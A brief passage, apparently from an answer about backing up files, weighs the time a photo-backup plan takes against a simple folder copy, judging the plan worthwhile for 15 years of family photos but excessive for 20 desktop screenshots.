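The plan takes about 55 minutes of the user's attention the first time and 25 minutes after that, including five minutes to start the copy, plus 50 minutes of computer time. That is reasonable for 15 years of family photos, but a quick copy of the folder would be enough for 20 screenshots on a desktop.
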